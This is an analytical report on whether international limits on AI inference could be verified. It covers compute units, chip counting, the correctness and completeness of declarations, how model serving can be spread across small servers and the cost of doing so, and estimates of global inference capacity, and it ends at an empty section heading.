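# Dispersed AI inference and the limits of verification

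## Training, inference and what a limit would have to check

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots and coding agents depend on two kinds of computation, training and inference. In training, a developer runs large amounts of data through a model and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Inference is running the trained model to produce outputs, without changing its parameters. When someone asks a chatbot to draft a letter, the chips perform inference to write the draft.

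States might one day agree to limit either training or inference. Most research so far concerns limits on frontier training runs, which produce the most capable models of their time. Limits on inference have had less attention. They would be hard to check because a trained model can run in many places at once, from the data centres of the hyperscalers (the largest cloud and internet companies, such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft) to office servers, laptops and phones. Rival states are unlikely to keep to an agreement for long if none of them can check that the others are complying.

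### Tokens, FLOP, H100-equivalents and open weights

Language models read and write text in tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word. Processing a token takes floating-point operations (FLOP), which are simple additions and multiplications. FLOP measure the amount of computation, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measure its speed. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. As a rule of thumb, inference takes two FLOP per token for every parameter the model uses. A model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time therefore needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so 10^24 FLOP would yield about five trillion tokens.

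Chips differ in speed, so analysts often convert mixed stocks into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after a widely used Nvidia chip. *AI Chip Sales*, a dataset from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, divides each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. By this method, one million of Google's TPUv7 chips equal 2.3 million H100e. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty, instead defines the unit by the H100's 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations per second. The two methods can give different totals for the same hardware, so an agreement would have to choose one.

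Either way, the unit measures what chips could do at full speed, which is only loosely related to what they produce. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out tasks in many steps) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. By those figures, a fixed cap in H100e would have allowed about 1.8 times as much agentic inference at the end of the year as at the start, because each unit of computing supported more of it.

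An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on machines it owns or rents, so a provider handles each request and could log it. Someone who has downloaded open weights can run the model without a provider. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, consider it infeasible to stop people from using models whose weights are already public. The International AI Safety Report (2025), an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed models.

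### Three kinds of inference limit

Current rules barely address inference. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares three of them: the European Union's AI Act, which presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a since-revoked American reporting rule with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and a non-statutory British code. All three base their obligations on training, and none covers inference. Ansari sees this as a growing gap, because developers can now get more out of a model by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. As an illustration, Ansari suggests that a capability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the operator uses enough compute for inference.

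The case for limits is also stronger the more capable existing models are. Scher and colleagues wrote their treaty mainly to stop dangerous training, but they accept that once a model could cause catastrophe simply by running, controls would have to cover inference too and be more invasive. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) suggests controlling access to the inference layer alongside thresholds for training.

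"A limit on inference" could mean several things, and they make very different demands on whoever has to check them.

The bluntest limit is a cap on total computing. A state might agree that all the AI chips on its territory will together perform no more than a set number of operations a month. The verifier would need a full inventory of the chips and some measure of how heavily they were used, but it would not need to know who used them or what for. It could do without the usage measure by calculating the most the chips could have done, which is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed and the time available. For ten thousand H100s over 30 days, that maximum is about 2.6 × 10^25 operations at 16-bit precision. By the same reasoning, states could cap inference indirectly by limiting how many chips exist. The MIRI draft allows for limits on annual chip production, though it does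 so to stop any state from building up the means to rush suddenly to superintelligence.

A cap per operator would instead restrict each company or agency. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared the thresholds in eight proposals for international AI agreements and found two with a similar limit, a hard cap on processing speed. The caps were 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP/s, the 16-bit speeds of roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. A speed cap could apply to inference as readily as to training, but to enforce one per operator, the verifier has to know who controls each chip. Ownership records don't show this because AI developers rent much of their hardware, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* distinguishes the computing a company uses from the computing it owns. An operator near its cap could also spread its work over subsidiaries or customer accounts. Harack, Trager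 and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, list a limit on the inference computing available to any one actor among the rules states might adopt, and note that it would require a verified system for identifying the actors.

The remaining option is a ban on certain uses, such as help with biological weapons. A verifier could learn almost nothing about such uses from the amount of computing. It would need to see requests and answers, or have trusted software examine them, and often it would need the context too. Harack and colleagues point out that the same search for software flaws may be legitimate for a defender and misuse for an attacker. They add that even a modest amount of use might be enough for something dangerous, so a verifier would have to examine a large proportion of all use, much of it private or secret. Scher and colleagues likewise judge it much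 easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than to verify that an existing one is not being used for dangerous work.

### Finding the hardware and adding up its use

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) defines verification as confirming whether parties keep to agreed rules. Most proposals for AI start from the chips because, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board explains in *Verification of Frontier AI*, people can copy data and algorithms at will, whereas computing hardware is physical. Inspectors can detect, measure and withhold it, and few companies make or own much of it. The board argues that hardware is detectable because large-scale development takes place in big clusters. Much of the dispute is over whether this argument also holds for inference.

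A verifier who starts from the chips has to locate them and total their use. MIRI's *Summary* of earlier work on verification treats these as separate goals, because knowing where a chip is does not reveal what it is doing. Inspectors can follow new chips from the factory, but they have to track down the ones already sold. To total use, they must establish how much work the located chips did over a period and, under some limits, who the work was for or what it was.

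A verifier would begin with declarations, which are formal reports by states or operators of what AI hardware they have and how they use it. Suppose a company declares that it has 6,000 chips at three sites and produced two trillion tokens that month. An inspector can ask whether the sites hold 6,000 chips, and whether those chips ran the stated model and produced the stated tokens. These checks would show whether the declaration is accurate, but not whether it is complete. The company might also have run unlogged jobs on the same chips, or it might have a fourth site.

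Nuclear inspectors have long made this distinction, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes as the difference between the "correctness" and "completeness" of a state's declarations. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the think tank RAND, adapted an IAEA framework to AI and divided completeness into two checks, one for undeclared uses of declared chips and one for undeclared collections of chips. The division matters because the two checks need different evidence. Meters, logs and repeat runs of declared work can all help an inspector at a known site, but they don't help find an undeclared one.

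Baker and colleagues also argue that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest check, because a party that wants to cheat will do so where it is least likely to get caught. Koopmanschap and Barten say the weakest check is the search for hidden hardware, which gets harder as facilities shrink. They warn that if the search fails, inspectors see only the computing that its owners choose to show them.

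### Why training is the easier case

A frontier training run suits this kind of checking well. One developer runs a single job on thousands of advanced chips for months, at one site or a few linked ones, and the chips must exchange data constantly. Scher and colleagues note that, with 2025 algorithms, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow cabling alone could limit a data centre to inference.

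Large training runs also need a minimum number of chips to finish in a practical time. The same authors calculate that 16 H100s working at half their peak 8-bit speed would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the level above which their treaty would prohibit training, so missing a cluster that small would matter little to an inspector enforcing the limit. Inference has no such minimum. The same 16 chips could start answering requests within minutes of loading a model that fits in their memory, and each answer would be useful by itself.

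Training and inference jobs also look different from the outside. Ansari contrasts the large, identifiable customers who book long training jobs with the huge number of small inference requests, many of them generated by software. A cloud company can ask a handful of training customers who they are and what they plan to do, but doing the same for every inference request would be much harder. Harack and colleagues add that most existing techniques for proving how an answer was produced run many times slower than the inference itself.

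Most chips that run AI models can also train them, so a verifier cannot separate training hardware from inference hardware and monitor only one. Training may also become dispersed. Harack and colleagues assume, as a deliberately pessimistic starting point, that developers will be able to train large models across many separate data centres with little loss of efficiency. Some inference, meanwhile, is concentrated, since one company may use tens of thousands of chips to serve its own models. The scheme proposed by Baker and colleagues would cover such a company because it treats thousands of chips under one owner as a single cluster, even when they are in many places. It excludes small-scale use, because checking that would mean intruding on small clusters and even consumer devices.

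### The argument against verifiable inference limits

These differences feed an argument that has four premises.

1. A limit on inference can be verified only if the verifier can locate the hardware and total its use.
2. Inference can be divided into small independent units.
3. A substantial share of inference runs where inspectors cannot count it, or would move there if a limit took effect.
4. That share is enough to defeat the limit's purpose.

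Therefore no inference limit can be verified beyond the largest providers.

The opening premise is almost true by definition, but not quite. A verifier that could not total the use might still estimate an upper bound from the number of chips. If the limit banned certain uses, even a perfect total would not be enough to verify compliance.

Even if AI work can be divided among many sites, that alone does not undermine a limit. A company could split its work among a thousand small sites, declare every one and admit inspectors to each. Checking them would be expensive, but nothing would be hidden. Dividing the work becomes a problem for the limit only if some sites go uncounted.

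The argument therefore depends heavily on the third premise, which combines a claim about the present with a prediction. Researchers can try to measure where inference runs today, but where it would run under a limit depends on how badly operators wanted to escape the limit and how much money, speed and quality they would have to give up to do so. A survey showing that nearly all inference runs in a few companies' data centres would not settle whether the prediction is right, because those companies have had no limit to escape.

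The unmonitored residual is the inference capacity that a monitoring system leaves unchecked, by design or by failure. Whether it defeats the system's purpose depends on what that purpose is. Two rival states that want to keep their total AI capacity roughly level might each tolerate a residual of five per cent in the other. If the aim is to prevent anyone from using a model to help make a pathogen, a single unmonitored machine might be too many. Baker and colleagues leave small-scale use outside their scheme, but concede that it is unclear whether frontier AI has to run at scale to be dangerous.

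## Why serving a model needs no single large cluster

Whether inference can be divided into small independent units depends on which parts of the work require chips to exchange data.

### From prompt to reply

Suppose a user pastes in an 8,000-token document and asks for a 1,000-token summary. The model handles this request in two phases. During prefill, it processes all 8,000 input tokens in parallel and produces the first token of the summary. During decode, it writes the rest one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it.

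During prefill, the model computes numbers called keys and values for each token, which it uses when processing later tokens. The chips keep these numbers in memory as the key-value (KV) cache, so the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every new token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs 500 KB per token, according to *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026), so the 9,000 tokens in this example would fill 4.5 GB. Some newer models compress the cache. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, needs only about 35 KB per token, based on figures in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026).

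Prefill and decode strain different parts of a chip. In prefill, the chip loads each parameter once and applies it to thousands of tokens, so its arithmetic speed limits the speed of this phase. In decode, it reads the parameters from memory again for every new token and does very little arithmetic with them. The arithmetic units therefore sit idle while they wait for data, as the review *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Data centres often run the phases on separate groups of chips for this reason, while smaller machines usually run both on the same chips, according to *HyPAIC* (2026), a design for a personal computer that could run trillion-parameter models.

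Operators reduce the idle time by batching, which means that one replica (a complete working copy of the model) processes a group of requests at the same time. If 64 users are waiting for their next token, the chips can read the parameters once and use them for all 64. Current software lets requests join and leave the batch as they start and finish, a technique that *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) calls continuous batching. Batching does not reduce reads of the KV cache, because each request has its own cache that the chips must read.

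Larger batches raise a server's total output but slow the output each user gets. *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 INT4 on Kimi K2.5/K2.6*, by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, reports tests of a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips. When the server handled four requests at a time, each user got 91 tokens per second. With 64 requests, each user got 17, but the server's total output was three times as high.

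### Requests are independent of one another

Chips read the parameters once for all the requests in a batch, but the model could answer any of those requests alone. An operator who wants to serve twice as many users can load a second replica on other chips and send half of the requests there. The replicas need to be connected to users but not to each other, so the second could be in the next rack or in another country. Light takes about 50 milliseconds to travel 10,000 km through optical fibre. A 1,000-token reply takes 29 seconds at 35 tokens per second, so few users would notice the added delay.

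Long conversations are a partial exception. A replica that still holds the cache from the previous turn has to process only the new tokens. *About InferenceX*, SemiAnalysis' guide to its benchmark, therefore describes it as essential to route all turns of a conversation to the same replica. If they land on different ones, most of the reuse is lost. Another replica can rebuild the cache from the text, but it has to repeat the prefill, which would take a lot of compute for a coding agent with a history of 100,000 tokens and many short turns. This is a reason to keep each session on one replica, but different sessions can still run in different places.

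Data centres in orbit would be an extreme case of this independence. Van Berkel (2026), in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, treats a satellite with 100 kilowatts of solar power as roughly equal to one rack of AI chips. Serving a trillion-parameter model with eight replicas would take a handful of racks, and van Berkel thinks a single satellite could soon run such a model and handle its own stream of prompts. But by a calculation that van Berkel describes as crude, training the model across 8,000 satellites would cost at least a hundred times as much as training it on the ground, because the links between satellites are slow.

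### Training has to keep its copies in step

Large training runs also use many copies of a model. Each copy processes its own share of the data and calculates a gradient, which is a list of proposed adjustments, one for each parameter. If each copy applied only its own adjustments, the copies would become different models. In standard training, they therefore average their gradients at every step, and none can continue until the average is ready.

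The size of a gradient is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used for each value (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, *The Life of a Token*, 2026). For a trillion parameters at 2 bytes each, that is 2 TB per copy of the model at every training step. A 1,000-token reply is about 4 KB of text, or one 500-millionth as much data. At 60 megabits per second, which Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) takes as a typical home upload speed, the gradient would take three days to send and the reply about half a millisecond. Epoch AI estimates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, over such connections without compression would take 5,000 years.

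Setting up a new replica requires one large transfer, to deliver the model's weights. The compressed files of Kimi K2.6 total about 594 GB, according to the Bulgarian supercomputing centre Discoverer in *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*. A connection of one gigabit per second would carry them in about 80 minutes, and they would also fit on a portable drive. After that, the replica can answer requests indefinitely without another transfer of that size.

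Compression considerably reduces the training figure of 2 TB. In DiLoCo, a method published in 2023, each copy trains alone for many steps before the copies combine their changes. Epoch AI reports that its developers went up to 500 steps with only a small loss of quality. Spread over 500 steps, 2 TB becomes 4 GB per step, which is still a million times the size of the reply. Other techniques send each number at lower precision or send only the largest changes.

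*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) notes, however, that longer gaps between exchanges make results worse, because the copies drift further apart before they combine. Adding participants also makes results worse. Going from one to eight has about the same effect as cutting training compute 1.5-fold, according to Epoch AI's reading of published experiments, and a simple extrapolation to 10,000 participants implies that the same result would take six times the computation.

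Newer versions are more forgiving. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, had eight groups of chips train at their own pace and merge whatever updates were ready. The resulting models matched ordinarily trained ones at sizes up to nine billion parameters, and the method needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth. Nine billion parameters is far from the frontier, however, and at the end of 2025 the largest models trained over the open internet had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest runs. Companies with fast private links have gone further. Google divided the training of Gemini 2.5 among several neighbouring buildings, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*

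Training and inference are also less distinct than they used to be, because part of modern training consists of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a problem and then learns from the best. The startup Prime Intellect collected attempts from more than 800 machines to train INTELLECT-2, and Epoch AI reports that these machines used four times as much compute as the ones that updated the model.

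### Kimi K2.6 on a 72-chip rack

If replicas can be anywhere, how widely inference can be dispersed depends on how small a replica can be and how much efficiency it loses at that size. In May 2026, Epoch AI worked through an example using Kimi K2.6, which it ranked at the time as the most capable open model. K2.6 has one trillion parameters, which take up 500 GB at 4 bits (half a byte) each. It is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that most of its parameters belong to specialised blocks called experts. Each token passes through only a few experts, so only about 32 billion parameters are active for any one token.

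Epoch AI imagined the model on an Nvidia GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 tightly linked chips. Together they have 13.4 TB of memory, can read 576 TB from it per second, and can perform 7.2 × 10^17 4-bit operations per second. Two formulas determine how fast the rack can work:

compute time = operations needed ÷ operations per second

bandwidth time = bytes moved ÷ bytes the memory can deliver per second

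A chip can calculate and load data simultaneously, so the total is roughly the longer of the two times.

Take a batch of B requests, each with 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. The operations consist of two per active parameter for every token, plus those the model needs to refer back to earlier text. For prefill and decode together, they take the rack about 1.5 milliseconds per request:

compute time ≈ 1.5 × B milliseconds

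On the memory side, each of the 1,000 decode steps reads the 500 GB of parameters once for the whole batch, and about 0.28 GB of cache for each request:

bandwidth time ≈ 1,000 × (500 GB + 0.28 GB × B) ÷ 576 TB/s ≈ 868 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

With ten requests, the rack would spend 873 milliseconds reading memory and 15 calculating. The two times become equal at a batch of about 870. Beyond that point the rack is compute-bound, and a larger batch makes every user wait longer without producing tokens any faster. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, that point falls to a batch of about 130.

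Chips do not reach their advertised speeds in practice. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs and concluded that chips achieve about 65 per cent of peak arithmetic speed and 30 per cent of peak memory bandwidth, and that each step takes a further 5 milliseconds. With these corrections, it estimates that one rack produces 400,000 tokens per second, or about 5,600 per chip. The estimate includes speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large one checks them all at once.

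Even the corrected figure looks high next to direct measurements. In tests by SemiAnalysis, these racks processed 8,980 tokens per second per chip when each user received 64 per second. That total includes input tokens, which outnumber output tokens eight to one, so the output was about 1,000 tokens per second per chip, or 72,000 for a full rack. Epoch AI assumes slower replies, which allow larger batches, but notes that it calibrated on tests of systems much smaller than a full rack. The 400,000 is best treated as an estimate of what the hardware might do with well-tuned software.

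### The same model on eight or sixteen H100s

An H100 has 80 GB of memory and reads it at 3.35 TB per second, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. A standard server holds eight of them, for a total of 640 GB of memory and 26.8 TB per second of bandwidth.

K2.6 barely fits on eight H100s, which have 640 GB of memory in total. Its files take up 594 GB, somewhat more than the 500 GB in Epoch AI's calculation, and leave 46 GB for caches and working memory. Published advice differs on whether that is enough. vLLM's *Kimi K2.6*, a setup guide for a widely used serving program, lists eight H200s or about 640 GB in total. The cloud company Hyperstack calls eight H100s the minimum practical configuration and recommends H200s for production. SGLang's *Kimi K2.6*, the guide for a rival program, requires chips with at least 140 GB each, which rules out the H100. Sixteen H100s, a threshold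 in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, have 1,280 GB and leave plenty of room.

Epoch AI's formula and corrections also give an estimate of the output. H100s have no 4-bit arithmetic units, but even at 8 bits their calculations take less time than their memory reads in the cases below, so bandwidth sets the pace:

time per step ≈ (500 GB + 0.28 GB × B) ÷ 30 per cent of memory bandwidth + 5 milliseconds

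| Hardware | Requests at once | Time per step | Output tokens per second | Per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 64 | 69 ms | 920 | 115 |
| 16 H100s | 64 | 37 ms | 1,700 | 110 |
| 16 H100s | 500 | 45 ms | 11,200 | 700 |
| 72-chip GB200 rack (Epoch AI's estimate) | enough to be compute-bound | | 400,000 | 5,600 |

The H100 rows leave out speculative decoding, which would increase throughput. They also leave out any duplication of the caches across chips and the slower cables between two servers, both of which would reduce it. For the eight H200s that SemiAnalysis measured, the same formula predicts about 1,280 output tokens per second with 64 requests at once. The measured rate works out at about 1,040, so the H100 estimates are probably a little high but of the right order of magnitude.

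Moving from eight chips to sixteen does not raise output per chip if the batch stays at 64 requests. The benefit comes from the spare memory, which can hold the caches of several hundred more requests. With a batch of 500, each reading of the parameters serves nearly eight times as many users.

Output per chip is about 48 times lower on eight H100s than on the rack, and about eight times lower on sixteen H100s with the large batch. Small scale causes only part of this loss. A GB200 chip can do about five times as much arithmetic per second at 4 bits as an H100 can at 8 bits, so the age of the chips could account for up to a fivefold difference.

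Comparing chips of the same generation isolates the effect of scale better. The B200 is closely related to the chips in the GB200 rack but comes in ordinary eight-chip servers. When each user received 64 tokens per second, SemiAnalysis measured 3,754 tokens per second per chip on B200s and 8,980 on the rack, again counting input, which is an advantage of about 2.4 times for the rack. At 103 tokens per second per user, the B200s were 3 per cent ahead. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K2.6*, with results up to August 2026, shows a gap of only a third at 50 tokens per second.

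SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K2.6 on B200* indicates that some of the B200 results come from several servers working together, so these figures may understate how much throughput a single isolated server loses. In a May test, four B200s on their own produced 2,319 tokens per second per chip, at about 67 tokens per second for each user. That is roughly a quarter of the rack's figure, although the software may have improved between the two measurements.

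At very small batches, mixture-of-experts models are faster than the formula suggests, because the chips need to read only the experts that the current tokens use. For a single request, the chips read the 32 billion active parameters, or about 16 GB per token instead of 500 GB. The H200 measurements fit this. With four requests at a time, the server took 11 milliseconds per token, whereas reading all 500 GB would have taken 13 milliseconds even at full advertised speed. The advantage fades as the batch grows, because different requests need different experts. Each token uses eight of 385 experts in a layer, so if the choices were spread evenly, 64 requests would use about three quarters of them and 100 would use almost nine tenths. A small server therefore works best with a few users who want fast replies.

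### How far the division can go

A replica has to hold the whole model, and the chips within it depend on each other. When they share the work of each layer, they must exchange partial results many times for every token, which requires fast local links. One way to avoid needing such links between machines is to give each machine a run of consecutive layers and pass the results from one to the next. Prime Intellect has generated text on scattered machines this way, according to Epoch AI. In general, though, the natural unit to disperse for a model of this size is a server, not a chip.

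Long contexts require more memory. At 35 KB per token, a conversation of 128,000 tokens takes up about 4.5 GB in K2.6's compressed cache. The 46 GB left over on eight H100s would hold ten such conversations at most, and fewer in practice. Llama 3.1 405B, whose cache is uncompressed, would need 64 GB for just one.

Newer models are larger too. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to SemiAnalysis. At 4 bits each, they take up 1.4 TB. That is more than the 1.13 TB on an eight-chip H200 server, so vLLM's *Kimi K3* sets the model up on two linked servers. But chip memory has grown almost as fast. Eight B300s, from a newer generation, have 2.1 TB of usable memory in total, so K3 fits on a single server. The launch command in vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) splits the model over eight chips.

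An operator can also use fewer than eight chips by keeping part of the model in a computer's ordinary memory, which is cheaper but much slower. The K2.6 *deploy guidance* includes a configuration in which four AI chips hold some of the experts and the main processor handles the rest. Smaller models need far less hardware, and some can run on a laptop or phone.

### What dispersal costs

Whether an operator would choose to spread out depends on the economics. Large mixture-of-experts models cost least to run when many linked chips share the experts, because each chip then holds only a few and can apply them to tokens from a very large batch. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports that an earlier LMSYS deployment of another model, DeepSeek R1, spread the experts over 96 chips, separated prefill from decode, and got five times the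 throughput of a plainer way of splitting the model on H100s. According to a summary of SemiAnalysis's tests on the SemiWiki forum, the gain shrinks at small batches because the work then stays within one eight-chip server anyway.

Hardware costs follow the same pattern. SemiAnalysis estimates the hardware cost of serving K2.6 at 64 tokens per second per user at $0.06 per million tokens on the 72-chip rack and $0.13 on B200s. At a similar speed, the cost on eight H200s is about $0.60, ten times that of the rack. The firm warns that its cost figures for setups that separate prefill from decode are not strictly comparable with the others. A commercial provider with costs that much higher would struggle to compete, and these economies of scale affect how concentrated the market becomes.

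Someone who wants to avoid a limit may care less about price. SemiAnalysis estimates that an eight-chip H200 server costs about $270 a day to own and run. At the rate measured with 64 simultaneous requests, it would generate about 90 million tokens a day, or nearly 70 million words. An organisation that needs no more than that has no technical reason to use a large cluster.

Replacing a large cluster is harder. About 70 of these servers, with some 550 chips in total, would match the 72,000 output tokens per second that SemiAnalysis measured on one 72-chip rack, but users would get replies at about a quarter of the speed. With B200s, the operator would need fewer chips, perhaps two to four times as many as in the rack. An operator who moved a large service onto scattered servers would therefore have to buy many more chips, which would give inspectors who track chip sales more purchases to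 notice.

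## Counting the world's inference capacity

To cap inference, or to judge how much escapes a cap, a verifier needs to know how much capacity exists. No public register lists the world's AI chips, so researchers estimate the number from chip companies' sales.

### From company accounts to a number of chips

Nvidia's chips provide most of the world's AI computing power, and the company reports its data-centre revenue every quarter. Epoch AI combines accounts like these with analysts' and journalists' reports of chip prices, and with any sales volumes that companies disclose. At its simplest, the method is a division:

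chips sold ≈ revenue from a chip ÷ its average price

A media report said Google had ordered 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips by August 2024 for about $15 billion, or $37,500 each. At this price, $10 billion of revenue would mean about 267,000 chips. If the true average were $30,000, it would mean about 333,000. Any error in the assumed price therefore makes the chip count wrong, and the largest customers pay less than the average buyer.

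Epoch AI handles such doubts with a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a value for each uncertain quantity from a plausible range, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. Epoch AI publishes the median as its headline figure and the 5th and 95th percentiles as the range. The published range covers errors the researchers anticipated, such as a wrong price, but not hardware missing from the accounts they use.

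The researchers then convert the counts to H100e, using the 16-bit speed for chips that have no 8-bit mode.

Electricity offers a partial check. OpenAI has disclosed the total power capacity of its data centres, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100e. Such conversions are easy to get wrong because a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. According to Epoch AI, the site that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity for the equivalent of 700,000 H100s. That is 1.6 kilowatts per H100e, whereas a single H100 is rated at 0.7 kilowatts. Confusing the two figures would make an estimate wrong by a factor of more than two.

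### Chips sold and chips running

Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Fewer were running, because chips take time to go into service. If that takes one quarter, about 16 million H100e were operating, and if it takes two quarters, about 12 million were.

The lag exists because Nvidia and its competitors record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers. The assembler still has to build and ship the server, and the final owner may need weeks or months more to install it. The total excludes unsold chips in the makers' own warehouses.

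A delay of a few months matters this much because the stock is growing fast. On these figures, companies sold about eight million H100e in the second half of 2025, or 40 per cent of all they had ever sold. An inspector would therefore find millions of recently sold chips that, for ordinary reasons, were not yet running. A state that wanted to divert some could claim that they were still in transit or awaiting installation.

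Such totals go out of date quickly. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a stock of just over 15 million in January 2026, close to the 16 million that the later estimate implies for the end of September 2025.

Sales have kept growing since then. According to Epoch AI, the computing power that companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which produces Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. They amount to 2 million H100e, twice the previous quarter's total and a tenth of the computing power that all companies had sold by the end of 2025.

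These rates allow a rough update. If companies sold about 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025 and sales grew 2.5-fold a year, they sold another 19 million in the first three quarters of 2026, which would bring the total to about 39 million by the end of September. The whole stock has grown faster since 2022, by about 3.3-fold a year, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate the total would be 49 million. An estimate of 40 to 50 million is therefore reasonable for late 2026, but it is an extrapolation, and the number of chips in operation would again be lower.

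Company accounts give the least information about the newest hardware. Nvidia had begun shipping its Rubin chips by the autumn of 2026, but its latest results, for the quarter that ended in July, included no revenue from them.

### How much of the stock performs inference

The same chips also train models and run experiments. Epoch AI divides the hyperscalers' computing into three broad uses: renting chips to cloud customers, supplying the companies' own AI laboratories, and running products such as search features and systems that choose advertisements. It describes the relative size of the three as "quite unclear". Even a precise breakdown would not give the share used for inference, because each use includes both training and inference.

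Inference makes up 47 per cent of AI workloads, more than training, according to an industry estimate that the news site Forkast attributes to a July 2026 report by the trade publication HPCWire. The figure is not a measurement, and a "workload" could mean a job, an hour of chip time or a dollar of spending. If it means a share of computing, inference would have used between 5.6 and 9.4 million H100e at the end of 2025, depending on how many of the chips sold were already running.

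Definitions could shift the share as much as better data would. Choosing which advertisement to show someone is technically inference, since a trained model produces an output. Meta and Google do this on an enormous scale, and some of their models are now large transformers, the broad type of model that powers chatbots. A treaty meant to restrain AI agents would presumably exclude ad selection, but the verifier would then have to distinguish it from agents' work on the same chips. Reinforcement learning raises a similar problem, because an operator could label the attempts a model generates during training as either training or inference, whichever the agreement treated more leniently.

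### Why peak speed is a poor guide

Even if every chip did nothing but inference, H100e would be a poor measure of inference capacity, because memory bandwidth often limits decode more than arithmetic speed does. Nvidia's GB300 rack can perform 50 per cent more 4-bit operations per second than its GB200 rack, but both read memory at 576 TB per second. When memory bandwidth is the bottleneck, the GB300 rack is no faster at the same batch size. Its advantage in that case is 50 per cent more memory, which lets it hold more users' caches and serve a larger batch.

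Between more distant generations, peak arithmetic instead understates the gain in performance. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, replays recorded sessions of coding agents on a system and counts how many agents the system can support at an acceptable speed. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that the GB300 performed about 20 times as well in this benchmark as Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Its peak arithmetic advantage is about 7.5-fold, even with the GB300 working at 4 bits and the H100 at 8. The benchmark mainly measures agents per megawatt, so some of the remaining gap may come from lower power use.

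Batch size also changes the output of a single system. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes results that the benchmarking organisation MLCommons published in November for Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks. A rack handling 1,536 requests at once produced 48,929 output tokens per second, while a system of the same class handling five produced 804. Output differed sixty-fold, although the H100e rating was the same.

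Li's *Inference Performance Index* (2026) proposes a measure designed for inference. The index, which Epoch AI released in November, accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed, and expresses the result in GB300 equivalents. Li's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* uses the index and chip sales data to estimate the growth rates mentioned earlier, 4.6-fold a year for agentic inference and 2.6-fold for 8-bit computing power.

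The gap between the two rates compounds, so if both held for two years, each H100e in the world would support about three times as much agentic inference as it did at the start.

The difference between the two growth rates is uncertain, however. In May 2026, Epoch AI projected that inference capacity for a fixed model and context length would grow 3.4-fold a year, the same rate as computing power at the time, while memory bandwidth was growing 4.1-fold. The May projection modeled how one AI system uses a chip's arithmetic and memory, whereas the November index also covers the links between chips. Estimates of how far a cap in H100e would drift can evidently differ considerably depending on the method.

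Negotiators could write an inference index into an agreement instead, but someone would have to keep it current, because typical requests have changed quickly. In August 2026 SemiAnalysis added recorded agent traffic to its benchmark, which had previously used fixed-length requests. The recorded sessions have many turns, long contexts and bursts of activity from subagents. Any change in the test workload would favour some chips over others, so states with different hardware would have reason to argue over each revision.

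### From chips to tokens

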